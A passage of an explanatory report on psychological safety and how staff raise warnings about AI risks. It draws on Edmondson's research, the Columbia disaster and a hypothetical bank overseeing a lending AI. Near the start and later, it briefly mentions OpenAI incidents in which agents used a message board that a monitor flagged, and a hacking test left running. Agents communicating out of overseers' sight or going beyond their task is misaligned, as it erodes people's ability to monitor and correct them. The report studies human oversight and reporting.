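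Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his conclusion that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", and through all the right channels. The EU's AI Act already lets providers report serious incidents with partial information. A rule for notifying outsiders needs the same parts as an internal one, including a deadline. OpenAI's reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts cases involving third parties on a "Slow Track". Tom's Hardware quotes no deadline for these cases, only an intention to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". Anthropic told the hearing that it would notify Australian authorities within days. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering.

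### Fear, unclear duty, workload or misjudgement

The June warning is the easiest to explain because the responders misjudged the danger. They investigated the alert, knew about the message board and advised letting the test continue. They may also have lacked clear instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that what agents do doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident, and it is only now specifying who decides what. Overwork is possible, but OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts the on-call staff were handling.

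The record doesn't show what went wrong with the May warning. The team might have thought the message board was a curiosity, assumed that security already knew, told a manager who did nothing, or been afraid of holding up a training run. Unclear duty fits best with the rules OpenAI has written since, but those rules are weak evidence of what anyone was thinking in May. The lack of any mention of fear is also weak evidence that no one was afraid, because people who are afraid to raise a problem with their employer are unlikely to admit it to their employer's investigators.

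By its own account, OpenAI misjudged the Medicare case when it waited for more facts. Its duty may also have been unclear, because it published its reporting framework only after sending the email. Workload explains the time before August better than the time after it. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organisations, so finding the break-in could easily have taken weeks. A long queue of victims to notify might also have delayed the email. The tabled documents come from the government, so they can't show whether anyone inside OpenAI pressed for an earlier warning. In Australia, the email went unread for a day and a half, until the daily check of the inbox. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on the fifth day, and the news took about four more days to reach the prime minister's office.

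The bank could use a drill to look for weak points. An overseer sends a realistic warning on a Friday evening, and the risk team records how long it takes to reach someone who can suspend the system. If nobody opens it until Monday, the bank needs a duty rota. If the officer on duty reads it but waits for more proof, the bank needs a clearer threshold for acting. A drill can't show whether the overseer would have sent a real warning, because her employer asked her to send this one.

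## What psychological safety is and how it is measured

Whether an overseer at the bank would send a real warning depends partly on how she expects her colleagues to react. She might expect the head of lending to sigh about the backlog, or a teammate to remind her that her last alarm was false. Researchers have studied such expectations since the 1960s under the name psychological safety.

### The definition and its roots

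Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis introduced the term "psychological safety" in 1965, in work on how organisations change. They thought that people give up familiar ways of working only in a setting that "tolerates failure without retaliation, renunciation, or guilt" (quoted in Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017, *Psychological Safety*). In 1990 William Kahn used the idea to explain why some people put more of themselves into their jobs than others. For him, psychological safety meant feeling able to be oneself at work without harm to one's self-image, status or career.

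Schein, Bennis and Kahn described how an individual feels. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) applied the idea to teams. Most later researchers use Edmondson's definition of psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. An interpersonal risk is anything that might make a person look ignorant, incompetent or difficult. At the bank, it could mean asking what a risk score means, admitting to a missed payslip, or telling the head of lending that his system is faulty. In a psychologically safe team, people are confident that the others won't embarrass, reject or punish them for taking such risks. They seldom discuss this belief and mostly take it for granted.

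### What people confuse it with

Trust is the concept closest to psychological safety. Edmondson later distinguished them by who gives whom the benefit of the doubt. An overseer who trusts the head of lending gives it to him, while an overseer who feels psychologically safe expects others to give it to her when she takes a risk. She could trust him to keep every promise and still expect him to snap at her for slowing things down. Trust can also exist between just two people, while psychological safety describes a whole team. The two are harder to separate in practice, because trust is one ingredient of psychological safety, and Edmondson accepted that she could not conclusively distinguish them with her 1999 data.

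Comfort and agreement are easier to distinguish from psychological safety. Edmondson's concept doesn't require everyone to be cheerful all the time, and reporting a fault may be awkward in any team. Close-knit teams can even be worse at reporting faults, since people who like each other may avoid disagreeing. If the bank's five overseers are old friends who never question each other's decisions, they may be very comfortable together but have little psychological safety.

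Psychological safety differs from job security because it concerns what people expect from their colleagues, not what their employer can do to them. The law can protect people from some kinds of retaliation, but it can't stop colleagues from rolling their eyes. An overseer whom her employer could hardly dismiss may stay quiet because she doesn't want to look foolish, while a temp with a month left may say whatever he thinks.

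Edmondson's study of a team at a furniture factory suggests that psychological safety doesn't mean low standards, although some managers worry that it does. The team stained parts, and workers at the next stage sometimes told the team that a part had drips on it. One member recalled that under an earlier leader, the team would respond by looking for something the other workers had done wrong. By the time of the study, the team thanked those workers and removed the drips. The standard for a good finish hadn't dropped, and the team was now more likely to meet it.

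### Seven statements

To measure psychological safety, Edmondson had team members rate how accurately seven statements described their team, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). In paraphrase:

1. The team often holds a mistake against the person who made it.
2. Members can bring up problems and difficult subjects.
3. Members sometimes reject others for being different.
4. It is safe to take a risk on this team.
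5. It is hard to ask teammates for help.
6. Nobody here would deliberately undermine my work.
7. My teammates value and use my particular skills.

Statements 1, 3 and 5 describe an unsafe team, so the researcher reverses those answers by subtracting each from eight. Each person's score is the average of the seven answers, and the team's score is the average of its members' scores. The teams in Edmondson's study averaged 5.25.

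A belief counts as shared only if teammates give similar answers and different teams give different ones. In Edmondson's data, about 39% of the variation in people's answers about psychological safety lay between teams, compared with only 4% for how absorbed people were in their jobs, which is a personal matter. Psychological safety therefore seems to be a property of teams, although teammates still disagreed a good deal.

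A team average hides that disagreement. Suppose four of the bank's overseers score 6 and the fifth scores 2. The team averages 5.2, almost exactly the average in Edmondson's study, although the fifth overseer is afraid to speak. If she is the only one who knows how weekly payslips work, the bank has a serious problem that its survey doesn't reveal.

Publishing the individual scores would reveal the 2, but in a team of five, everyone might guess whose it was. Someone who is afraid to criticise her team may also be afraid to do so in a survey. Edmondson reduced this risk by labelling the questionnaires by team rather than by person, and most participants sealed theirs in envelopes that went to her at the university. The bank could likewise have an outsider run the survey and tell managers only whether anyone scored below 3.

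### Why better hospital units reported more errors

Edmondson became interested in psychological safety through an unexpected result. In the early 1990s she joined a team of researchers counting medication errors in hospitals. She surveyed the staff of eight units, expecting well-led units to make fewer errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which summarises her 1996 paper, reports that units whose members rated their nurse manager and unit more highly had higher rates of detected errors.

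It seemed unlikely that good leadership made nurses careless. Edmondson argued that the detected rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. The investigators read patients' records but also relied on staff to tell them about errors. Nurses in different units expected very different reactions if they reported one. One said that, because the drugs were toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". Another nurse in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), a nurse who had made a mistake said she was made to feel like a naughty two-year-old.

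The problem with counting reports is easiest to see with numbers. Leaving aside errors that investigators find by themselves,

reported errors = actual errors × share reported.

Suppose one hospital unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The first reports 16 errors and the second reports 8. A director who compared only the reports would praise the second unit, which made twice as many errors, and investigate the first.

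The study covered only eight units, so one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the pattern. Better-led units may also have differed in other ways, such as how sick their patients were. The study is therefore modest evidence that good leadership leads people to report more. It is much stronger evidence that error counts can mislead, because wherever people decide whether to report, the count depends on their willingness to report as well as on how many errors occur.

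The bank has this problem with its log of overturned decisions. If entries fall from six a month to two, the provider may have fixed the payslip reader, or the overseers may have stopped bothering. Planted files can help the bank tell which. If an overseer overturns 18 of 20 planted errors but logs only nine of them, she notices 90% of the errors and reports half of those she notices. The bank would still have to find out whether she is afraid, short of time, or unconvinced that anyone reads the log.

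The comparison with nurses is limited because the nurses were often reporting their own mistakes, while an overseer usually reports a machine's. Reporting a machine's mistake is less embarrassing, but it may also show that the overseer missed the same fault earlier or that her boss bought a bad system.

### Fifty-one teams at a furniture maker

Edmondson tested the idea more fully at a furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 427 people in 51 teams, including teams in sales, management, production and product development. 135 managers who received the teams' work rated how well the teams learned and performed. She also observed and interviewed some of the teams before and after the survey.

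She found that members of safer teams did more of what she called learning behaviour: asking for feedback, sharing information, talking about errors and testing assumptions. The correlation between psychological safety and learning behaviour was 0.80 when team members rated both, and 0.60 when outsiders rated the learning behaviour. (A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.) Team members' own ratings may overstate the link, because someone who likes her team may give it high marks for everything. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common, which here drops from 64% to 36% with outside ratings, still a strong relationship for a workplace survey.

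Managers who received the teams' work also tended to rate safer teams as better performers, with a correlation of 0.47. Once Edmondson accounted for learning behaviour, however, psychological safety no longer predicted performance. This fits her theory that safety improves performance through learning behaviour. If the bank's overseers feel safe but never share what they find, they will probably catch no more payslip faults than a nervous team would.

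Three of the teams did the same job, preparing brochures for furniture dealers, but scored 3.9, 5.0 and 5.9. In the lowest-scoring team, a member said the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". Its members had stopped asking each other questions, and some planned to leave. A company-wide survey would have averaged the three scores to a respectable 4.9. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the effect is "very much a local phenomenon" of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people. An AI company could therefore publish a good average for all its staff while its safety testers were afraid to speak up.

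The study surveyed one company at a single point in time, so it can't show the direction of cause and effect. Feeling safe may lead people to speak up, but people who speak up and suffer no harm will also come to feel safer. Edmondson thought it likely that each reinforces the other. A team that performs well may also be more relaxed about its mistakes. Two other teams returned no questionnaires. They said they were too busy, which may be true, but they may also have been afraid to answer.

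### What 136 samples add up to

Many researchers have since used Edmondson's scale or something like it. Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. They included dissertations and unpublished papers, because journals tend to favour striking results. Their main correlations, corrected for the imprecision of the questionnaires, were:

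| Psychological safety and... | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sharing information | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Voice | 0.31 | Too few studies |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The row most relevant to oversight is voice, which has only a moderate correlation with psychological safety, at 0.31. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of people in the half of a workforce that feels safer speak up more than the typical employee, compared with 40% in the other half. That difference is worth having, but many people still say little despite feeling safe or speak up despite being nervous.

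Voice in these studies mostly means suggesting improvements to how people work, such as shortening a form, which few managers mind. Telling the head of lending to suspend the system in the last week of the quarter is much riskier, so 0.31 may not be a good guide to how people behave when the stakes are high. Psychological safety could matter more then because there is more to fear, but it could also matter less because people also worry about things their teammates don't control, such as the bank's profits.

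The performance figures need more caution. Among individuals, the correlation between psychological safety and performance was 0.40 when somebody judged the performance, but 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure. The latter accounts for only about half of 1% of the variation, so raising employees' psychological safety scores is unlikely to improve a company's sales figures much. Published studies of individuals gave a correlation of 0.54 and unpublished ones 0.19. Neither gap was statistically significant for teams, so the team result looks more reliable, although the correlation was smaller to begin with. For learning behaviour, the gap between published and unpublished studies was also not statistically significant.

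Some working conditions were also associated with higher psychological safety scores. Among individuals, the correlation was 0.44 for good relations with a leader and 0.63 for a clear role. The second figure comes from only six samples. It does fit the experience of the tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations without knowing what it was supposed to do, because it is hard to report a fault with confidence without knowing what counts as one.

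The link between psychological safety and task performance may also vary with national culture. Frazier and colleagues compared countries where people tend to find uncertainty threatening, such as Germany, Japan and Spain, with countries where they tolerate it better, such as the United States and Sweden. The correlation was 0.78 in the first group and 0.29 in the second. Only four samples came from the first group, so its figure could easily change. Still, most of the research comes from countries in the second group, so a bank in Frankfurt can't assume that American results apply to it unchanged.

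### Software teams

Software teams resemble AI developers more closely than nurses or furniture makers do. Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, sorted 112 studies from 2006 to June 2026 by topic and finding. The studies most often linked psychological safety to productivity, software quality, innovation, satisfaction, and better communication and decisions. Common barriers included workload, poor communication and problems with leadership.

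A mapping study like this shows what researchers have looked at. The 112 studies didn't all test the same claim, and Manzoor and colleagues point out that researchers have defined and measured psychological safety in different ways. They also found little evidence on which practices raise it or how long the effect lasts, so a company that finds a low score has little research to guide its response.

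In *Antecedents of Psychological Safety in Agile Software Development Teams*, Alami, Zahedi and Krancher (2023) tried to find out what creates psychological safety in teams that use agile methods, building software in short cycles and adjusting the plan as they go. They interviewed 18 developers and testers, drew hypotheses from the answers, and then surveyed 365 people. Teams felt safer when members were open with each other, didn't assign blame, and made decisions together, and when leaders took responsibility for creating safety.

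Three other plausible factors showed no such effect: the team's autonomy, its spare time, and technical practices that provide a safety net. The result for technical practices matters to the bank because another tool is the easiest thing to buy. The result for autonomy is less certain, since Alami and colleagues mention an earlier study of agile teams in which autonomy did make a difference, and Frazier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 among individuals. The bank might reasonably give its overseers more freedom for other reasons, but it shouldn't count on this to make them speak up.

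Alami and colleagues recruited their interviewees through industry contacts, then through the interviewees' acquaintances. Seventeen of the 18 rated their team's psychological safety as high. People in unsafe teams may be less willing to discuss the subject with a stranger. The researchers recognised this bias and relied on the larger survey to correct it.

They also reworded Edmondson's statement about rejecting people for being different so that it concerns rejecting people's ideas, and added examples to her statement about risk, including raising difficult issues and admitting gaps in one's knowledge. These changes probably make the scale better suited to software teams, but a score of 5.5 on one version may not be equivalent to 5.5 on the other. The bank should keep using one version so that it can at least compare its own results from year to year.

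### People who work with AI

In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm about their use of AI tools. Employees who felt psychologically safer were more likely to use the tools. Among those who used them, psychological safety didn't predict how often they did so or how long they had been doing so. The pattern was the same for junior and senior staff and across regions.

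This tells the bank little about whether people report risks, although it involves both psychological safety and AI. An employee who tries an AI tool is usually doing what her employer wants, but an overseer who reports that the tool is harming customers may be doing the opposite. Staff could therefore be enthusiastic about AI and still not report its faults.

Reich and colleagues' measure of psychological safety would also cause problems in a study of reporting. They averaged 11 statements, one of which was that team members raise concerns about the team's plans or decisions. Psychological safety is supposed to encourage that behaviour, so if the bank used this average to predict whether overseers raise concerns, the predictor would already include part of what it was meant to predict. The average score of 3.91 is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes a seven-point scale in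 one place and a five-point scale in another. The score is just below the middle of the first scale but fairly high on the second.

In *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, Seth and Edmondson (2026) argue that mistakes by AI tools create "trust ambiguity", in which people lose confidence in both the AI's output and their own judgement. At the bank, an overseer who disagrees with the system may not know which of them is wrong. If she reports a fault and the system turns out to be right, she looks as if she doesn't understand lending. She could ask a human colleague to explain their reasoning before she reported a fault, but the AI system may not be able to give her an explanation she can check.

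Seth and Edmondson advise leaders to treat the introduction of AI as something the team has to learn together, to be open about their own mistakes, and to agree beforehand on how to handle failures. Their article appeared in a management magazine and does not test this advice. But they identify a reason for silence that Edmondson's seven statements barely cover, which is that an overseer can doubt what she has seen even when she is sure of her colleagues' goodwill.

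None of these studies looks specifically at people who develop frontier AI. Manzoor and colleagues group AI developers with other software teams, Alami and colleagues interviewed people who built products such as insurance software and a cryptocurrency platform, and Reich and colleagues surveyed consultants. Their results suggest what might matter at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, but they don't show how safe employees there feel.

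### Too much of a good thing

In 2023 Liat Eldor and colleagues reported that very high levels of psychological safety could harm performance in routine work. Edmondson had already written in 1999 that learning behaviour takes time and may achieve nothing, so a team with highly repetitive work and little to improve could become less efficient. Her example was an assembly line where a machine sets the pace. Lost time may not be the whole explanation, because people who never worry about a colleague's reaction might also become careless.

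An overseer's job looks routine, since she reads 40 similar files a day. Suppose the bank's five overseers spend half an hour together each day discussing odd cases. The meeting takes two and a half hours of their combined time, enough to read 30 files at five minutes each. If it displaced those files, the team would read 170 a day rather than 200 and would need about 18 days instead of 15 to see three misread payslips. An overseer who never discusses cases with anyone would need 75 days. The meeting is well worth the time while unknown faults remain. If months of meetings turned up nothing new because the system changed so little, the bank could sensibly hold them once a week.

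### A team that talks freely under a manager who passes nothing on

Suppose the bank puts a team leader between the overseers and the head of lending. He is kind and patient, thanks people for raising problems, and never blames anyone for a mistake. In the first week, the overseers tell him about the misread payslips. He agrees it sounds serious but does nothing, and the system keeps wrongly refusing ten people a day.

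This team is psychologically safe by Edmondson's definition. It would score high on her survey, because all seven statements concern how people treat each other within the team. The definition was never meant to cover what happens to a warning after someone raises it, so the bank would be wrong to show its board a score of 6.5 as proof that warnings get through.

The team leader may be silent for the same reason as an overseer. He also belongs to a team of managers who report to the head of lending, and he may expect them to blame him for the backlog. Similarly, some members of a product development team in Edmondson's study didn't want to question their assignment because they worried about "getting their hands slapped by management". To find out whether the team leader has this fear, someone would have to survey the bank's managers as a separate team.

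He may also feel safe but think that ten refusals out of 10,000 decisions don't matter. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have made a similar misjudgement when they advised against stopping the hacking test in June 2026. A manager who thinks this way needs a clear rule about what to pass on, and making him feel safer won't help.

The overseers may not keep speaking up for long either. Edmondson suggested that people admit errors when they expect no rejection and also believe that the team can do something useful with the information. Her evidence for the second condition was mixed. Confidence in the team helped predict learning behaviour, beyond what psychological safety predicted, when outsiders rated that behaviour but not when members rated their own. Her questions about confidence also covered only whether the team could reach its own goals. The bank's overseers depend on somebody else to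 change the software, so believing that the information will be used probably matters more for them than it did at the furniture maker.

The bank can check for this failure without a survey by comparing the faults in the overseers' log with the warnings that the chief risk officer received. The escalation rule proposed for the bank would also let overseers bypass the team leader by taking a third matching case straight to the chief risk officer. But an overseer with one strange file and a hunch would still have only the team leader to tell.

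## Whether leaders must create psychological safety

The overseers under the kind team leader felt safe, and the payslip fault carried on anyway. Psychological safety clearly isn't enough to get a fault fixed. It could still be something a company can't do without, and the argument that leaders must create it has four premises:

1. Staff who work closely with a system see some risks before anyone else does.
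2. They often keep what they see to themselves.
3. How leaders behave affects whether staff speak.
4. What staff say can change what the organisation does.

So leaders who are responsible for preventing harm must make it safe to speak up.

The conclusion also assumes that leaders have no easier way to get the same information. If software found every fault that the overseers find, the bank could ignore the overseers' fears without making its loans any less safe.

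### Seeing a risk and keeping quiet about it

Staff sometimes see risks first. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board about a month before a monitoring tool's alert led the company's responders to it. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of 421 developers surveyed in 2024 had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. But regret can come long after a release, so this is weak evidence that they saw the harm before their managers did.

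Working close to a system can also narrow a person's view. An overseer who reads 40 files a day can't see that borrowers across the whole bank are gradually becoming riskier, but an analyst with the repayment data can. This doesn't refute the first premise, which is only that staff see some risks first. However, a bank that relied on its overseers alone would miss other risks.

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken gave the best-known statement of the second premise in their 2000 paper "Organizational Silence". They argued that in many organisations most employees know about certain problems but don't dare tell their superiors. They traced this to managers who fear negative feedback and who believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and give staff few ways to report bad news. Staff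 then come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous and isn't worth the effort.

That paper is theoretical and contains no measurements. Three years later, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. That threshold is easy to meet, though, and some silence is useful, because the risk team would have no time for serious doubts if the overseers reported every passing one. The argument depends on people withholding concerns that matter, and these are hard to count because an unraised concern usually leaves no record.

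### Fear and futility

Morrison and Milliken's two beliefs fit into a simple model. A person speaks up when

chance of being heard × benefit > chance of punishment × cost of punishment.

"Punishment" includes anything unpleasant that follows speaking up, from an eye-roll to being fired. The chances are her own estimates, which may be wrong. The benefit is whatever a correction is worth to her. This is one reason for silence, because at the bank most of the benefit goes to applicants she will never meet, while she bears all the punishment.

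Suppose an overseer values a correction at 100 points and a bad performance review at minus 200. She thinks that if she speaks up, she has a 20% chance of being heard and a 15% chance of a bad review. Her expected gain is 20 points and her expected loss is 30, so she keeps quiet. If the head of lending convinces her that the chance of a bad review is only 5%, her expected loss falls to 10 and she speaks up.

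Her colleague has already reported the payslip fault twice and heard nothing back. He puts his chance of being heard at 1%, so his left side is 1. He stays silent even under the new, safer conditions, because 1 is less than 10. If the bank removed all his fear, the right side would be zero and he would speak under the model, but only just. Writing a third report takes an hour, and if he counts that hour as a loss of even 5 points, he won't bother. Even if he does write it, he still expects a 99% chance that the system will go on refusing ten people a day, because removing his fear doesn't make him think he is more likely to be heard.

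People don't do these sums in their heads, and some speak up out of duty regardless of what they expect to happen. The model is still useful for sorting advice. At a 2024 workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Amy Edmondson listed several barriers to raising safety concerns: oppressive hierarchies, fear of seeming incompetent, and fear of seeming negative. These mostly belong on the right side of the formula. A leader who removed all of them could still have staff who had stopped reporting because their reports never led to action.

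### The Columbia investigation

Fear and futility both seem to have played a part in the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off and hit the left wing. NASA engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, and they or their colleagues asked for them through several channels. Mission managers didn't pursue the requests and stopped one already under way. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts.

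The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August and concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It described an email in which one engineer, Rodney Rocha, called the refusal to seek pictures wrong and bordering on irresponsible. Rocha showed the email to a colleague but never sent it. The Board also found that managers should have required proof that the shuttle was safe. Instead, the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, which they couldn't do without the pictures.

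Fear was only part of the problem in the Columbia disaster, though people often cite it as a case of frightened engineers. Rocha and others did speak up, and he held back his strongest warning, in an email he never sent, only after managers had turned down requests for images of the shuttle. By then he had reason to doubt that they would listen. A friendlier meeting might have led him to send the email, but the managers would still have needed a reason to change their minds. NASA could have given them that reason with a rule like OpenAI's new one, under which staff pause a run unless they can establish that an alert is false.

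The case also gives some support to the fourth premise. At the Board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had recognised the damage early in the flight. It judged that sending a second shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue the crew would have been difficult but feasible. Nobody can know whether a rescue would have worked. One accident also can't show how often an ignored warning turns out to be right, since investigators study disasters rather than flights where engineers worried about foam and the shuttle landed safely.

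### What leaders' behaviour changes

The third premise has the most systematic evidence. In 2006 Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson published a survey of 1,440 staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. People in higher-status professions, such as doctors, tended to feel safer than those in lower-status ones, such as respiratory therapists. The gap was smaller in units whose leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions. At the bank, the overseers probably rank below the loan officers and data scientists, so they may have the most to gain from a leader who asks for their opinion.

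James Detert and Ethan Burris (2007) studied 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Staff who thought their manager was open to ideas were more likely to suggest improvements, largely because they felt safer doing so. A manager's ability to inspire people was less consistently linked to speaking up. Leadership was most strongly linked to speaking up among the best-performing employees, so a manager who seems closed to ideas may not hear the most useful ones.

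Neither study assigned leaders to behave differently, so the results could have another explanation, such as managers becoming more open because their staff bring them good ideas. The strongest test of this objection is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran one with about 1,000 teams at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis in autumn 2021.

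For six weeks, managers in two of the three groups received emails asking them to meet one-on-one with each team member every week. One group also got a one-page guide to discussing what mattered to the employee as a person, such as career hopes or work-life balance. The other got a guide to removing obstacles to the employee's work. Managers in the control group were told only that the company was studying meeting habits.

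The researchers measured safety by asking team members how much they agreed, from 0 to 100, that their team valued different perspectives and that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues. The average score was about 83 at the start. Scores in the first group rose by 1.8 points relative to the control group, which would move a team from the middle of the company's ranking to about the 56th percentile. The group that discussed obstacles gained 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

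The effect was small, but many managers seem to have put in little effort, since they could ignore the emails and apparently did so at least in part. Among the 138 teams with calendar data, those in the first group added only about one meeting per employee every three months. The third of teams with the lowest psychological safety gained 4.4 points from discussing personal needs, while the safest third, which already scored above 90, gained nothing measurable. If this holds elsewhere, the bank should begin with the team that feels least safe. In their 2025 revision, Castro and colleagues add that the interventions worked especially well for junior leaders and in mostly male teams.

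The main result covers only 508 teams, about half of those in the trial, because it includes only teams with at least five answers in each survey. If the emails affected which teams answered, the comparison is less reliable. Castro and colleagues also didn't count how many concerns people raised, so the trial is evidence that managers can make people feel safer, but not that those people then report more faults.

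A separate survey poses a particular problem for the argument. It asked staff whether they felt free to speak their mind in the company as a whole without fear of negative consequences. Their answers hardly changed, although the data can't rule out a rise of up to about two points. An overseer may feel safe telling her own manager about the payslips and still be afraid of what the executives will think. The head of lending can't remove that fear alone, because the executives would also have to change how they behave.

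The third premise therefore holds in a modest form. *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety*, a journal article about such interventions, cites its authors' earlier research, which found that psychological safety and an employee's relationship with her manager were key drivers of whether she felt able to raise ethical concerns. The Sandoz/Novartis trial improved both, but an employee who feels able to raise a concern may still not raise it.

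### What leaders can do

Common advice to leaders is to ask for objections, thank whoever brings bad news, report back on what was done about it, and admit their own mistakes. Researchers have tested some of this advice more thoroughly than the rest. In a field experiment published in 2022, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant randomly assigned some leaders to tell their teams about criticism they had received, and others to ask their teams for feedback. A year later, teams whose leaders had shared criticism felt safer. Asking for feedback had no lasting effect, partly because some leaders became defensive or did not act on the answers.

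| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One-to-one meetings about what matters to the employee | Randomised trial: small rise in felt safety |
| One-to-one meetings about obstacles to the work | Same trial: no clear effect on average, but a 3-point rise in teams with middling scores |
| Admitting weaknesses by sharing criticism received | Field experiment: teams felt safer a year later |
| Asking for objections | Surveys link it to safety, but asking for feedback had no lasting effect in the field experiment |
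| Thanking the person who brings bad news | Surveys only, and mixed with other inclusive behaviour |
| Reporting back on what happened | No test in any of these studies |

Reporting back is the only practice in the table that directly addresses the feeling that speaking up is futile, and it has the weakest evidence. It is still worth doing, because the tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations doubted that their feedback mattered, even after better software had made the task more pleasant. The bank could test the practice cheaply by sending half its overseers a monthly note on what happened to each fault they logged, then comparing how many of its planted errors each half reports.

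Leaders can also undermine psychological safety with a badly chosen reward. Cristina Banks, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can give them a reason not to report accidents. If the head of lending's bonus depends on a year without incidents, an overseer who reports one may doubt that his thanks are sincere.

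### The case for power and incentives

The fourth premise, that speaking up can change decisions, faces the most serious objection. The objection is that staff fail to prevent harm mainly because they lack the power to make anyone act, so teaching managers to listen well addresses the less important problem.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns they had had while building software, and interviewed 21 of them. The most telling evidence comes from one engineer who spoke up in two situations. In the first, he noticed a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes. Everyone was on edge after several high-profile crane accidents, and a big investigation traced the problem to a data entry mistake. In the second, a client wanted software that rounded down the location of houses, which would have denied some people insurance.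 The engineer suggested that the software give a third answer, "maybe", for houses near the boundary. The client cut him off, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

The engineer was willing to speak both times, and he had a technical solution the second time. The difference was whether the people in charge wanted the problem solved. Widder and colleagues sort concerns by how much of the organisation's plans they call into question, from a bug, to an intended feature, a whole product, and finally the company's reason for existing. Wider concerns were harder to resolve. An interviewee at a payday lender thought objecting to the business model was pointless because it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

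The head of lending at the bank might be glad to hear about the payslip fault, because it is a bug. An overseer who objected that the bank deliberately approved people who couldn't afford their loans would be threatening its revenue. Psychological safety probably helps staff much more with reporting a bug than with raising that kind of objection.

A pleasant manager doesn't necessarily make it easier for staff to raise concerns. One engineer's boss wanted an app to track where workers were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed switching the tracking off whenever workers left the work site. His boss agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the idea as too much work. Some respondents found it harder to object because their boss was friendly, and one found it easier when he worked remotely and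 cared less about his manager's opinion.

Money and immigration status also affected what people could risk. One interviewee had inherited life insurance money and didn't need his pay. Another described Indian colleagues on US work visas, who often have to leave the country if they lose their jobs and can't find new ones quickly. In the model, being on a visa makes punishment more harmful, and a manager's warmth can't reduce that harm.

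These are serious points, but they don't settle whether power matters more than climate. Respondents volunteered because they had concerns to report, and Widder and colleagues accept that their results can't show how common any concern is. They didn't measure psychological safety or compare its effect with that of power. Their respondents also described climate itself as a barrier. Several mentioned hostile or authoritarian management, and the crane engineer said that in one job he felt safe raising concerns because of his good rapport with his client.

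The better reply to the rival view is that power and climate multiply each other. Imagine 100 overseers who have each found a different fault. In a frightening company that ignores warnings, perhaps 20 of them speak and the company acts on a fifth of what they say, so it fixes four faults:

| | Acts on 20% of warnings | Acts on 80% of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 overseers speak | 4 faults fixed | 16 faults fixed |
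| 60 overseers speak | 12 faults fixed | 48 faults fixed |

In this invented example, making staff feel safe leads to 8 more faults being fixed, making the company act on warnings leads to 12 more, and doing both leads to 44 more. With these numbers, a company that could make only one change should act on the warnings it already gets. The example leaves out one real effect that favours the rival view. When a company acts on warnings, staff see that speaking up works, so more of them will do it.

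A company can also give staff power directly. One respondent's employer let anyone decline to work on software for military use without first having to persuade a manager. The bank's rule that three matching faults go straight to the chief risk officer works similarly. At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who worked closely with users but had little authority in their team and had to compromise on practices they considered important. She wanted leaders to watch for such imbalances.

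Some people raise risks without psychological safety, so "must" is too strong if it means that nobody does. One engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he would not risk patients' lives by rushing out an update to hospital software. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. But most people aren't willing to risk their jobs, and a bank that hires five overseers can't assume that they are. If it relies on them to report faults, it has to make reporting safe and then act on what they report. The evidence for this duty is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of meeting it.

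### A healthy risk culture under the EU Code

A few AI companies have already committed to part of this duty in writing. Measure 8.3 of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and ensuring that the people responsible for managing systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models, such as threats to public health or security.

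The measure gives seven examples of signs that a company has a healthy risk culture:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Staff who assess risks have incentives and enough independence to do so without bias.
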